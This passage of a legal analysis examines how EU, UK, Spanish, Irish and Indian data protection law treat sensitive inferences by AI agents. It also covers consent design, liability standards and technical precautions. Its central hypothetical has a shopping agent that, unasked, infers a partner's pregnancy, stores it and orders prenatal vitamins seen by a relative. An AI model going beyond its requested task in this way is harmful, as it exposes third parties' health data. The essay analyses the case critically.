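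Washington's law comes closest to requiring consent before an inference is made. This is hard to implement in an agent because a language model may connect the church hall with the alcohol-free beer as soon as it reads about them. The developer can more easily limit what the agent reads than what it infers. For example, the agent could check only which evenings are free, and not read her orders and searches until she agrees.

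Asking for consent before using a conclusion fits Solove's and Aggarwal's emphasis on what companies do with data. It also lets a person give different answers for different uses, such as allowing the agent to choose a suitable restaurant but not to tell anyone why. In the EU, however, drawing the conclusion is already processing, so later consent would not make the inference lawful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also warns that a model may act on an attribute it never names, in which case the agent might never ask.

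The EU bans a few inferences from faces and some targeted advertising even when people consent. A similar ban here would restrict the woman less than it first appears, because she could tell the agent that she does not drink. That would be provided data, in words she chose. A ban on disclosing such conclusions to employers or insurers would be easier to justify than a ban on drawing them, since someone who needs a job may feel unable to refuse consent.

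### When asking reveals the conclusion

Asking permission can itself disclose the inference. If the agent displays "You seem to be in recovery, so shall I avoid wine bars?" while the woman is sharing her screen with colleagues, they will see it too. The question might also reveal an illness a user did not know she had.

A vaguer question does not solve this if the agent asks only the people it suspects. Suppose that 40 of an agent's 1,000 users are in recovery, and that the agent suspects 60 users, 30 of them correctly. Suppose instead that it asks all 1,000 whether it may consider their health, and that half of those in recovery refuse, as do 10% of everyone else.

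| Group | Users | In recovery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Users it asks, if it asks only those it suspects | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Users who refuse, if it asks everyone | 116 | 20 | about 17% |

If the company asks only selected users, anyone who sees that a user received the question can infer that she has an even chance of being in recovery. Asking everyone removes that clue, but a refusal is still informative. The company could reduce what a refusal reveals by treating it the same as no answer and not recording which of the two occurred.

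The more precisely a consent question describes the conclusion, the more it reveals to anyone who sees it. But if the question is vague enough to be safe, the answer may not be specific enough to count as explicit consent. For the dinner, the agent can avoid this problem by offering everyone a filter for restaurants with good alcohol-free drinks. The woman can select it without giving a reason, and the agent does not need one.

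The designs that rely on her consent do not protect her guests. If the agent infers from a colleague's emails that he is in recovery, she cannot consent for him, and asking her would tell her about his illness. Asking him would reveal that her agent had drawn conclusions about his health from his emails. The safest course is for the agent to ask all the guests what they would like to eat and drink, and not to use or keep any conclusion about why they answered as they did.

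## An AI agent that infers a pregnancy: who is responsible

No court appears to have decided who is legally responsible for a sensitive conclusion that an AI agent reached without being asked. A hypothetical case can show which situations the existing rules cover.

Tom uses a shopping agent to keep his household supplied. A shopping company sells the agent under its own name, runs it on another firm's language model and connects it to a supermarket's ordering tool. Tom has let the agent read his emailed receipts and his calendar. The receipts include a pregnancy test and ginger sweets for nausea, and a calendar entry reads "Anna, scan, 10:30". When Tom asks for the usual weekly shop, the agent infers that Anna, his partner, is pregnant, saves this in its memory and adds prenatal vitamins to the order. The order appears on a supermarket account that the couple share with Tom's mother, whom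 they had not told.

### What regulators have said about agents

Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO does not present its January 2026 report as "formal regulatory expectations". In the report, the ICO predicts that some organisations will blame their agents for errors, but it rejects that defence because an agent is not a legal entity and the organisation remains responsible for how it uses personal information.

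The ICO also wants companies to assess beforehand whether an agent could infer and use special category data. If it could, the company needs a legal ground and an Article 9 exception, and should tell people about the possibility. Alternatively, the company could put technical limits on the agent. The ICO doubts that explicit consent will work unless users have a real choice. For example, an agent could do its job adequately without sensitive data and personalise more for users who want that.

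The ICO is also concerned that companies will define their purposes broadly enough to cover whatever an agent might do. If the shopping company's stated purpose is "helping with everyday life", almost any inference about Anna fits. A narrower purpose, such as "reordering household goods", would let a regulator ask why the agent needed to read about a scan.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, followed on 18 February with a much longer document, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls the AEPD the first European authority to publish such elaborate guidance on agents. The AEPD treats an agent as a means that a controller chooses, never as a purpose in itself. It warns that a company that does not control its agent's reasoning may end up with inferences about new categories of data, and so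 may breach Article 9. The guidance is for organisations and excludes domestic use, so it helps more with the shopping company's duties than with Tom's.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not appear to have issued guidance on agents by early December 2026. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, concern training data. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, incidentally collecting sensitive data is not automatically unlawful under the draft if the company has concrete safeguards before, during and after training. The draft does not cover an agent's incidental conclusions, though a developer might want the same leniency for them. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised to issue joint guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection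 law fit together.

Ireland may act sooner, because its Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU authority for many of the largest technology companies. In September the DPC published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Woollacott reported in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026) that the DPC expected more cases involving agents. On 4 December, the DPC disclosed in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global companies about agents in the preceding weeks.

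### Five stages of the inference

The agent's conduct divides into five stages, and the GDPR probably applies at all of them.

| Stage | What happens | Does EU law apply? | Where authority is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inference is possible | The agent reads the receipts and the calendar | Probably, because together they point to a pregnancy | Records the agent could open but has not |
| It appears in the reasoning | The agent's working notes contain "Anna is probably pregnant" | Probably | Conclusions the model never writes out |
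| It is stored | The memory contains "Anna pregnant" | Yes | How Anna can find an entry in Tom's account |
| It is acted on | The agent orders prenatal vitamins | Yes | When an agent's purchase becomes a significant automated decision |
| It is disclosed | Tom's mother sees the order | Yes | How the companies share responsibility |

A pregnancy test on a receipt could be for a friend, but a test followed by a scan in Anna's name is strong evidence that she is pregnant. Under the CJEU's rulings, the shopping company is therefore probably processing Anna's health data once the agent has read about both, even if the agent draws no conclusion from them.

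Many agents write working notes before they act. The GDPR covers any automated operation on personal data and sets no minimum duration, so deleting the notes a second later would not exempt them. A human personal shopper who merely thought a customer was pregnant would not be covered, because the GDPR applies only to automated processing and organised files.

A model might also add the vitamins without writing a note. Any conclusion would then exist only briefly, as numbers inside the model. The closest authority is a 2024 EDPB opinion on whether a trained model contains personal data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the answer depends on whether someone could extract the data from the model. By analogy, a hidden conclusion might count as personal data if a test could reliably detect it, but nobody seems to have applied the opinion to a single run of an agent.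 Anna may not need an answer, since the receipts and the order are covered anyway.

EU law applies most clearly to storage, although this is perhaps the most awkward case for Anna. The shopping company got her appointment from Tom, so in principle it has to notify her, unless an exception such as disproportionate effort applies. But it may have no contact details for her except Tom's address, and a letter sent there about her health data could itself reveal the pregnancy. If Anna asks what the company holds about her, the entry may be hard to find because it is in Tom's account, possibly under "partner". The AEPD wants companies to design an agent's memory so that people can exercise their rights over it, and recognises that the memory may contain data about people who should not be in it.

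When the agent places the order, it sends the supermarket further health data. Article 22, on automated decisions, probably does not apply to the order. Following EU guidelines, the AEPD asks whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting effect on them, or exclude them from something, and ordering a bottle of vitamins does none of these. Anna would have a much better argument that Article 22 applies if the agent also managed the couple's insurance and chose a policy that excluded maternity care because it expected a claim.

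Disclosure gives Anna the strongest claim for compensation. Tom's mother can confirm what she saw, and the order has a date.

### The companies' roles

The shopping company is probably a controller, because it decided what the agent may read, whether it has a memory and what it can buy without asking. Even if the company never decided to look for pregnancies, it chose an agent that draws its own conclusions, and a controller is responsible for the means it chooses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly describes an agent as the controller's instrument under both EU and Indian law. The book adds that this establishes who is liable for the processing, but not whether the agent had authority to act or whether anyone can reverse what it did.

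The AEPD suggests working out the other roles by asking what relationship the companies would have if people did the work instead of an agent. A model provider that answers the shopping company's queries resembles a contractor, so it is a processor unless it also keeps the conversation to train its next model.

If the shopping company downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the model's provider never handles Anna's data. The provider therefore has no role under the GDPR in this inference, even though it built the model. The GDPR's preamble says only that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account.

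The supermarket sells goods on its own behalf, so it is a controller for the order and the account. The AEPD treats a car rental firm the same way when an agent fetches an employee's billing information from it. The supermarket would have shown the vitamins to Tom's mother even if Tom had typed the order himself. It may be responsible for an account that gives customers no way to hide a purchase, but it could not have known that nobody had asked for this purchase.

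The CJEU's *Fashion ID* ruling (2019) suggests how to divide responsibility. A German clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The Court held that the retailer was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook then did with them. On that approach, the shopping company is responsible for the inference and for placing the order, and the supermarket is responsible for the display. If the two companies had designed the display together for their mutual benefit, they could be joint controllers for it too, as Xandr and Grindr were for advertising data.

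### The household exemption and the partner

The GDPR does not apply to what a person does as part of a "purely personal or household activity". The CJEU reads this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it denied the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer whose web page mentioned a colleague's injured foot, because anyone on the internet could read the page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it denied the exemption to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. Buying groceries through an account shared by three relatives is much more clearly a household activity. Tom therefore probably has no duties to Anna under the GDPR, even though he gave the agent access to the calendar. He would lose the exemption if he ran a catering business and used the agent to keep notes on a pregnant client.

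The exemption does not protect the companies. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. The shopping company might argue that Tom is the controller and it is only his processor. If that were right, the only controller would be exempt, and nobody would need a legal ground for using Anna's data. A calendar service that just stores what Tom types has a reasonable claim to be his processor. The shopping company's claim is weaker, because its agent analyses the entries and the company set the rules for what the agent remembers and buys.

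If the shopping company is a controller, it needs an Article 9 exception to process Anna's health data. The only realistic exception is her explicit consent, which Tom cannot give for her. On a strict reading, the agent would break the law just by opening a calendar that mentions a partner's scan. Many services that search or sort people's messages would break it in the same way, so courts may hesitate to interpret Article 9 that strictly.

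They could follow the CJEU, which applied the ban to search engines only once someone asked for a result to be removed. The shopping company would then have to delete the entry when Anna objected. That would be too late for Anna, who would probably learn of the entry only when Tom's mother congratulated her. A better compromise would let an agent read incidental details about other people where the user's task requires it, but would require the company to get a person's consent before storing or using a new sensitive conclusion about her. No European court has adopted this distinction.

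Anna would be worse off if Tom ran an open model on his own laptop. There would be no shopping company to hold responsible, and Tom would be exempt. She might have a claim under national privacy law, such as the English tort of misuse of private information, but she would have to bring it against her own partner.

### The argument from Indian law

Indian law offers a route that does not depend on a list of sensitive traits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, published in October 2026, argues that an agent's unrequested inference of a protected trait breaches purpose limitation under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which takes effect in stages until 2027. Its example is the lender's agent that infers a customer's gender from her name while writing a repayment reminder. The argument runs roughly as follows:

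1. The Act covers any data about an identifiable individual, whether she supplied them or someone derived them. The inferred gender is therefore personal data.
2. A company may process personal data only with consent for a specified purpose, or for one of the "legitimate uses" that the Act lists.
3. The GDPR lets a company adopt a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. The Indian Act has no such test, so any new purpose needs fresh consent or a listed use.
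4. The lender's notice did not mention gender, and nobody asked the agent to infer it. The inference is therefore outside the purpose the customer accepted.
5. The lender is responsible for whatever processing its agent carries out.

If this is right, a customer would not have to show that the lender intended the inference or that it hurt her. The argument would also cover inferences about money.

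The fourth step is the weak one, because a conclusion that the notice omits is not necessarily a new purpose. A notice describes purposes, such as managing loans, and the lender could reply that the agent inferred gender for that purpose, to address the customer properly. The shopping company could similarly say that the vitamins were part of the shopping.

The Act provides a better basis for the same result. Consent covers only the personal data necessary for the specified purpose. One of the Act's illustrations is a telemedicine app that asks for a patient's phone contacts. Her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app does not need them to treat her. Similarly, a lender can send a reminder without knowing the customer's gender, and an agent can reorder milk without knowing that anyone is pregnant. This argument still leaves room for dispute. If Tom had asked the agent to anticipate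 what the household would need over the next year, a pregnancy would be very relevant.

Either version also gives companies a reason to write broader notices. A lender could add that its software "may draw conclusions about you to improve our service". The Act requires consent to be specific, so consent based on this notice might be invalid, but no Indian court appears to have ruled on such wording.

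Anna's position is different because she has not given the shopping company any consent and none of the listed uses clearly applies, so she would not need to argue about purpose. But by the same reasoning, almost every calendar entry that mentions another person would be a problem too, and Indian courts would face the same difficulty as European ones.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) starts instead from *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 ruling in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. It argues that protection should extend to the "consequential use" of an inferred characterisation, and that an institution should need evidence for the inference. For example, a job applicant may accept that his employment history is accurate but dispute that it shows poor integrity. A right to correct the history would not help him,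 but a duty to justify the inference might. That duty would not help Anna, because the agent had good evidence and its inference was correct.

### Three standards of liability

Legislators writing a specific rule for agents could choose among three standards. Under strict liability, the company pays for any damage from an unrequested inference, even if the company was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it could have foreseen that kind of inference and failed to take reasonable precautions. Under a use-only rule, the company is responsible only if the agent acts on the inference or discloses it.

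| What happened | Strict liability | Negligence | Use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent noted the pregnancy and discarded the note | Liable, but with little or no damage to compensate | Liable for any damage that reasonable precautions would have prevented | Not liable |
| It stored the pregnancy and nobody else saw | Liable for any distress | Liable if reasonable precautions would have prevented it | Not liable |
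| Tom's mother saw the order, and the company had taken no precautions | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Tom's mother saw the order despite reasonable precautions | Liable | Not liable | Liable |

Under negligence, whether a company should have foreseen the inference depends largely on how generally a court describes it. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would infer Anna's pregnancy from these particular entries. But Target was predicting pregnancies from shopping well over a decade ago, so any company selling a shopping agent should expect it to infer someone's pregnancy eventually. The ICO's advice to assess what an agent could infer supports the general description. If courts agree, a company will rarely be able to claim that a health inference was unforeseeable, and cases will depend on the precautions it took. The claim would be more credible if the agent had inferred a gambling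 addiction from parking receipts.

Some invented figures illustrate how strict liability and negligence differ. Suppose unprompted suggestions lead to 100 disclosures like Anna's a year, each causing €500 of harm, or €50,000 in total. A system that holds back sensitive items until the user approves them costs €20,000 a year and prevents 80 of the disclosures. A company that doesn't use it is negligent, because the system would prevent €40,000 of harm, twice what it costs.

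With the system in place, 20 disclosures remain, causing €10,000 of harm. The 20 victims bear that loss under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability. Suppose also that the suggestions are worth €25,000 a year to the company and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence, the company would keep them and make €5,000 after paying for the system. Under strict liability, it would lose €5,000 and drop them. Dropping them is the better outcome, because the precautions and remaining harm cost €30,000 in total, which is more than the suggestions are worth.

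This assumes that every victim claims compensation. If only one in ten does, a company with no precautions expects to pay €5,000 a year, far less than the system costs. Neither standard would then give the company a financial reason to pay for the system without fines or group claims.

The use-only rule is the easiest to apply, because an order leaves more evidence than an inference. It also fits the view of Solove and Aggarwal that the law should focus on harmful uses. But it would let the shopping company keep a record of Anna's pregnancy indefinitely, where a hacker could find it or the agent could rely on it undetected. Treating storage as a use would remove much of this weakness.

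EU law already has an intermediate standard for compensation. In a December 2023 case about the medical service of a German health insurer, the CJEU held that Article 82 of the GDPR presumes the controller is at fault unless it proves otherwise. A company that chose to run the agent without Anna's consent would struggle to prove it was not at fault, so in her case the standard would be close to strict liability.

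A presumption of fault seems the best of these options once an agent stores, uses or discloses a conclusion, because the company can produce the agent's records and its own tests, which Anna cannot inspect. Compensation is a poor remedy when a note lasted a second and harmed nobody, and regulators can deal with those cases by checking the company's precautions.

### What precautions can achieve

Limiting what an agent reads is the only precaution that works at all five stages. The ICO says that companies should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful one day. In the AEPD's example, an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. Tom's agent could similarly query the calendar for which evenings the couple will be at home, without reading the entries. It would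 still see the pregnancy test unless it also skipped pharmacy items on receipts.

Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to give an agent access to more information gradually, as it proved reliable, while others thought an agent needs plenty of context from the start to work well. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AEPD told users to give agents keys, not blank cheques. This is sensible, but Tom could easily think of his calendar as harmless. The AEPD's February guidance also warns organisations against shifting all responsibility to users.

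Telling the agent not to infer pregnancy would not reliably stop it from using the conclusion without saying so. The AEPD suggests placing filters between the agent's steps, possibly small language models, to detect special category data that the task does not need. Such a filter has to recognise the signs of a pregnancy to block them, so it makes the same inference. This is still an improvement if the filter discards its result immediately and the agent never receives it.

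A check on the order would be simpler. The agent could hold back any health product that Tom has not bought before and ask him privately to approve it. The AEPD recommends human approval for irreversible actions, including payments and sending messages. But approval works only if the person reviews each request carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a lending example in which one person reviews about 300 of an agent's proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Tom will probably not read a list of 40 groceries carefully either, so the agent should show him the vitamins separately.

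Limiting an agent's memory reduces later harm. The AEPD recommends fixed retention periods, separate memories for different tasks and users, and a way to switch off persistent memory, which it distinguishes from telling an agent to ignore what it has stored. Deleting the "pregnant" entry after the order would not have stopped the vitamins, but it could prevent worse harm, such as the agent continuing to suggest baby clothes if Anna had a miscarriage.

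Deletion also may not last, because the receipts and the calendar entry remain and the agent could draw the same conclusion from them the following week. The company could store an instruction never to infer anything about Anna's health, but the instruction itself would suggest there was something to find. Blocking health inferences about everyone except the user would avoid singling her out.

Logs make it possible to check the other precautions. Without them, Anna could not show that the agent, not Tom, chose the vitamins, and the company could not show that its filter worked. But a full log keeps a second copy of "Anna is probably pregnant" after the company has deleted the first from memory. The AEPD calls logs both a safeguard and a risk. It is particularly concerned about language models that serve many tasks, because their logs can collect inferences about everyone involved.

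Its solution is for shared components to record where a request came from and its type, but not its content, which would go only into a separate log for each task. For Tom's order, that log could show that the agent read the calendar and the receipts at 9:02, added an item nobody had requested and sent the order at 9:03. Anna could prove most of her case from this without the agent's working notes. The name of the item would still reveal the pregnancy, so the company would have to restrict access to the log and set a date for deleting it. If that date came too early, the evidence would be gone before Anna knew there was anything to complain about. The company should at least suspend deletion once it receives a complaint, which Xandr failed to do while under investigation.
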